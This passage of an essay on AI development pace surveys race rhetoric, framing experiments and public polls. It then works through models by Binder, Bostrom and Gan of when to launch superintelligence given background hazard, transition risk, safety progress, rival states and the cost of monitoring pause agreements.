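His answers vary in strength. The shrinking gap is good evidence that a lead can disappear quickly, but the gap may have started to widen again since he wrote, as new chip controls take effect. Much of the research behind his second answer concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to laws that deliberately limit a product's capabilities. His claim that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests may explain its popularity, but only his other arguments can show that it is mistaken.

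People worried about powerful AI, as well as people who wanted fewer rules, helped make the case for racing to build it. Transformer reports that officials in the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and that Jason Matheny, who was in those circles, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The belief that AGI was near and would give its owner lasting dominance made it seem essential to build it before China did. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the language of an AI arms race to older anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, which would give that language an appeal independent of any evidence about chips or models.

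*Mainframes*, a 2020 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles. Over seven years, the number of articles that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank. The study predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how common such language is now.

### Experiments on wording

The most relevant large experiment is part of Zhang and Dafoe's (2019) survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence*. Everyone first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some participants then read one of three randomly assigned messages, and all participants gave their views on investing in military AI and on cooperating with China.

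| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead (a national security official) | Little |
| The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war (Elon Musk) | Cut agreement with more military investment by 27% |
| The same risk, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all (Stephen Hawking) | Little |

The appeal to stay ahead may have had little effect because all the participants had already read about an arms race. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what effect the word "race" has. It also didn't measure views on regulation. The results for Musk's and Hawking's messages are another reason for caution, since both messages warned of war but only one clearly changed opinions.

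Other tests are smaller or vary something else. The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which about half of 42 people read about a sudden Chinese breakthrough before estimating the chance of cooperation. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could distinguish only a very large effect from chance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were most likely to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners can learn from this which dangers move people, but little about the effect of a deadline.

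*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts, nobody raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no control group.

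None of these experiments measures support for the same regulation with and without the words "race" or "deadline", so the effect of those words on support is unknown. A test would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

### Polls on speed and safety

Americans tell pollsters that they want the United States to lead in AI and also want stricter rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to be the world's leader. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) asked people to choose between rules and speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If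 It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that added the possibility of falling behind China to the choice.

| Poll | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | How important is it for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
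| Change Research, 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026, as NDTV reports | Have technology companies done enough to prevent harm to society? | 73% said no |

Advocates of speed can truthfully cite RAND's result, and advocates of rules can cite the other three. The questions that force a choice are the most useful, because otherwise people can ask for everything. For instance, the seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation", without mentioning any drawback. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, which suggests that concern about AI is not limited to Americans.

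The groups that commission polls have interests too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include writers and musicians who could lose work to AI. The poll's result agrees with those of Gallup and Change Research, which makes it easier to believe. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and that most of them therefore supported a binding international agreement.

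None of these polls measured how many months of delay people would accept, or how much of the American lead they would give up. A majority for "stricter rules" could include people who want better incident reports and people who want to ban superintelligence. The polls can't show how dangerous AI is, but they are relevant to Haggstrom's demand for consent, because most Americans in these polls haven't agreed to go as fast as possible.

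## Calculating the pace, with worked examples

Choosing a pace requires considering the background hazard, the transition risk and the rate of safety progress together. Binder's model, published on the EA Forum in 2021, combines all three to calculate how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if their only goal is to avoid extinction or an equally permanent loss. Bostrom describes the model as a minimalist treatment of the timing problem.

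### The rule for when to launch

Suppose people could launch superintelligence whenever they liked. Until they do, they face a constant background hazard b. The launch has a chance p of causing a permanent catastrophe, and if it goes well, the background hazard ends for good. Safety research reduces p at a continuous rate r, so after t years p = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. If research cuts p by 10% a year, then r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

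People have to survive the wait and then the launch. The chance of surviving both is

S(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

For people who have survived so far, each further moment of waiting changes their chances in two ways. The background hazard lowers them at the rate b(1 − p), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Safety work raises them at the rate rp. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss:

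rp > b(1 − p), which is the same as p > b/(b + r)

So the rule is to wait until the transition risk falls to b/(b + r), then launch. If p* is this threshold, the wait lasts ln(p₀/p*)/r years. As in Bostrom's calculation, a higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the threshold.

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the rule implies that people should launch at once even if the launch has a 99% chance of killing everyone. This strange result arises because in the model the background hazard lasts forever unless a launch ends it. If a hazard of 0.1% a year would instead end by itself after 50 years, people would have a 95% chance of surviving without ever launching, compared with 1% if they took the 99% risk.

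Apart from figures credited to Bostrom or Gan, the waits and probabilities below are original arithmetic. Their inputs are illustrations and not forecasts.

### One case with three background hazards

Suppose the transition risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The 20% is above the most plausible range of 5% to 15%, but inside the wider range of 1% to 30%.

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or 0.94%. The risk takes about 29 years to fall from 20% to that level.

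If an advocate of speed is right that collapse has a 50% chance of happening within 30 years and would be permanent, the hazard is 2.3% a year, the threshold rises to 18%, and the best wait is about one year. This belief about collapse therefore does support a much earlier launch.

But the forecast of collapse may include dangers from AI. If half of the hazard comes from AI, and slower development would avoid that half, only 1.2% a year belongs in b. The threshold then falls to 9.9%, and the wait grows to about 6.7 years, more than six times as long as when b includes the whole hazard.

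The table gives the chance of coming through for different waits.

| Wait before launch | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 1.2% a year | Hazard 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 81.9% | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| 5 years | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| 10 years | 92.1% | 82.9% | 73.8% |
| 20 years | 95.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |
| 30 years | 96.2% | 70.1% | 49.6% |

With the lowest hazard, the first ten years of waiting provide three-quarters of the possible gain, and the last ten add less than one percentage point. The 29-year figure therefore matters much less than it seems, because a launch after 20 years would be nearly as safe.

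In the five-year row, waiting gains 7.8 percentage points over an immediate launch if the hazard is 0.1% and loses 1.4 if it is 2.3%. For someone who doesn't know which hazard is right, waiting five years is the better bet unless the higher one is at least 84% likely.

These waits run from today to the launch, so they include the time needed to develop superintelligence as well as any deliberate pause. If development took another five years, a best wait of 29 years would mean a 24-year pause, and a best wait of one year would mean no pause.

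### When AI removes only part of the hazard

A successful launch might not end the background hazard. Superintelligence could, for example, prevent pandemics but leave governments as likely to fight each other as before. Some hazard would then remain every year, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero whatever people did. A more useful aim would be to maximize the expected number of years before a permanent catastrophe.

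Let f be the fraction of the hazard that a successful launch removes. Without a launch, people can expect to survive for 1/b years. After a successful one, they can expect 1/(b(1 − f)). Launching after t years gives

E(t) = (1 − e^(−bt))/b + e^(−bt)(1 − p)/(b(1 − f))

The first term counts the years before the launch and the other counts the years after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new threshold:

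p* = fb/(b + r)

With a hazard of 2.3% and f = 0.5, a successful launch would double expected survival from 43 years to 87. The threshold would fall from 18% to 9%, and the wait would grow from one year to about 7.6 years. If AI removed only a tenth of the hazard, the wait would be 23 years. If it removed none, the threshold would be zero, and people who cared only about survival should never launch.

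At 10% progress a year, the risk takes 6.6 years to halve, so each halving of the threshold adds 6.6 years to the wait. If half of the 2.3% hazard came from AI and a launch would remove only half of the rest, the best wait would be about 13 years. An advocate who overlooked both corrections would launch 12 years too soon.

### Deaths during the wait

In the 0.1% case, about 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the 29-year wait if the annual number of deaths stayed the same. The calculation excludes these deaths because it counts only catastrophes that end or permanently ruin humanity's future.

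Bostrom counts them by putting ordinary mortality where Binder has the background hazard. His threshold is

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. This is the same as fb/(b + r), with m₀ in place of b and f = (m₀ − m₁)/m₀. With his values of 1/40 and 1/1,400, a successful launch removes 97% of the hazard. The threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. A 20% risk that falls by 10% a year reaches that level in about eight months, which reproduces the figure in his paper.

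The 29-year and eight-month answers are based on the same transition risk and rate of safety progress. Part of the difference between them comes from whose losses count, which better evidence about AI cannot settle. Part also comes from the assumed death rate, which is a factual matter. With a rate closer to the actual one, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about ten years.

### Which inputs change the answer most

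The next table keeps the starting risk at 20% and varies the other two inputs. The aim is still to maximize the chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

| Background hazard a year | 2% safety progress a year | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 105 years | 36 years | 14 years |
| 0.1% | 72 years | 29 years | 12 years |
| 0.5% | 5 months | 14 years | 7.5 years |
| 2.3% | No wait | 1 year | 3.3 years |

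When safety progress is slow, the length of the wait is extremely sensitive to the background hazard. With progress of 2% a year, raising the hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% cuts the wait from 72 years to five months. With progress of 30% a year, the same change cuts it only from 12 years to 7.5. People who expect fast safety progress can therefore agree on a delay of several years even if they disagree about how near collapse is.

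As in Bostrom's results, faster progress can shorten or lengthen the wait. Here it shortens the wait when the background hazard is 0.1% or less and lengthens it when the hazard is 2.3%.

The starting risk matters less than one might expect. With a hazard of 0.1% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 16 years for a 5% risk, 22 years for 10% and 33 years for 30%. If the starting risk is below about 0.9%, it is best not to wait. Someone who puts the risk at 30% would wait only about twice as long as someone who puts it at 5%, but would gain far more by waiting.

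For a short delay, calculating the gain in safety is more informative than calculating the ideal wait. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year. If safety work reduces the risk from AI by 2%, 10% or 30% a year, a two-year delay raises the chance of coming through from 80% to 80.6%, 83.6% or 90% respectively. The case for his plan depends much more on the rate of safety progress than on the exact background hazard.

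### Adding a rival

Binder's model has a single decision-maker, but a country that slows down may let another launch first. Suppose slowing down would cut the risk of a country's own launch from 20% to 15%, while a launch by its rival would carry a risk of 25%. Let q be the chance that the rival overtakes because of the slowdown. The total risk of going slowly is then

15% × (1 − q) + 25% × q

which is lower than 20% as long as q is below 50%. In general, slowing down is better when

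q < (risk at full speed − risk when slower)/(rival's risk − risk when slower)

If the rival's risk were 45%, the break-even chance would fall to 17%. If the rival's risk were only 20%, slowing down could never increase the risk of catastrophe. A country might also want to avoid its rival's success even without an accident. If it considers that outcome as bad as ten more percentage points of catastrophe risk, the break-even chance falls from 50% to 25%.

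The example assumes that a country going at full speed is certain to stay ahead. If it had a 20% chance of being overtaken even at full speed, its total risk at that pace would be 21%, and slowing down would be better as long as the chance of being overtaken stayed below 60%. The advocate of speed has to show how much a slowdown *adds* to the chance of being overtaken, because some of that chance exists even at full speed.

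The answer also depends on whether the first launch prevents the next one. If both countries would launch regardless of who was first, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be 40% if the first country hurried and 36% if it slowed down. Slowing down would reduce the danger even if the rival overtook it.

A separate calculation gives how long a leader can slow down before q becomes large. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These numbers describe a scenario based largely on judgments by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates of China's position.

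Gan also finds that a rule can make one country's AI safer but the world less safe. In his scenario, a cap on the leader's monthly risk does this if the follower keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, which lets the follower catch up when both have highly capable AI.

A state can pause with less fear of being overtaken if its rival pauses too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates when pausing is a state's best response to its rival. A state should pause when the potential harm from unaligned superintelligence outweighs its expected gain from racing. The level of risk at which this happens depends on the capability gap between the two states. Fear of AI can therefore give even a selfish state a reason to pause, though its rival may have a different threshold.

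An agreement to pause may not last as long as it should under Binder's rule. In Gan's model, both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so either could make a secret advance in less and less time. Inspectors must watch more and more closely, until the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

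If safety progress reduced the risk by 10% a year, 18.9 months would cut a 20% risk only to about 17%. At 30% a year, the risk would fall to 11%. If rivals can't keep an agreement for decades, the amount of safety work they do while it lasts matters much more.

### What the model leaves out

In Binder's model the transition risk falls as time passes, but in reality it falls when people do safety work. This can favour either pace. A pause that leaves safety researchers idle only adds background hazard, while one that gives them more computing power can achieve in one year what would otherwise take two. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a month's pause reduces the total hazard by roughly

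mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard from the models already in use. In his scenario, a company that moves its research computing power to safety during a pause learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. A company that gives all its research and safety computing power to customers learns half as fast as usual.

The simple model also omits the danger from weaker AI during the wait, which Gan represents as w. If existing models added 0.3% a year to a background hazard of 0.1%, and only superintelligence could remove that added danger, the best wait would fall from 29 years to 16. The danger from weaker AI therefore favours an earlier launch, but it also favours pausing before the models in use become very dangerous. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and even a pause devoted to safety stops being worthwhile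 after month 16.7, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge could reduce little of the hazard still to come. However, an earlier pause isn't always best if researchers learn more from stronger models, as Bostrom expects.

The possibility of recovering from a collapse favours waiting. If only one collapse in ten were permanent, a 50% chance of collapse within 30 years would imply a 0.23% annual hazard of permanent loss. The best wait would then be 21 years instead of one. Also removing the half of the hazard that comes from AI would increase the best wait to 28 years. The correction is smaller on the person-affecting view.

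The model also omits gains in wealth, which give anyone who values prosperity a further reason to launch early. As with Jones's planner, the strength of that reason depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches the same conclusion for an extinction risk that rises as the economy grows. If each doubling of consumption adds less to welfare than the one before, a planner accepts very little of that risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

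Uncertainty about the inputs can lengthen or shorten the best wait. Suppose the background hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.3%. Using the average hazard, 1.2%, gives a wait of 6.3 years, but averaging the chances of survival gives about seven, because the longer civilisation survives, the more likely it is that the lower hazard was the right one. Uncertainty about safety progress has a larger effect, and it shortens the wait. Suppose the hazard is 0.1%, research is equally likely to cut the risk by 20% a year or not at all, and people must fix the launch date in advance. The best wait is then 14 years instead of 29, because by that point research will either have removed most of the risk or never will.

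People don't have to fix the launch date in advance, however. The chance to learn while waiting favours delay, because they can end a delay but can't undo a launch. Suppose the 20% risk is the average of two equally likely values, 2% and 38%, and a year of testing would show which is true. With a background hazard of 2.3%, the best fixed date gives an 80.1% chance of survival. If people test for a year, launch at once if the risk is 2%, and otherwise keep working until it falls to 18%, their chance is 81.9%, even if safety work makes no progress during that year. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to deploy AGI, leaves the value of this option to future research. The option is worth less in a race, because a rival may launch before the tests are finished, and it is worth nothing if a dangerous model can pass them.
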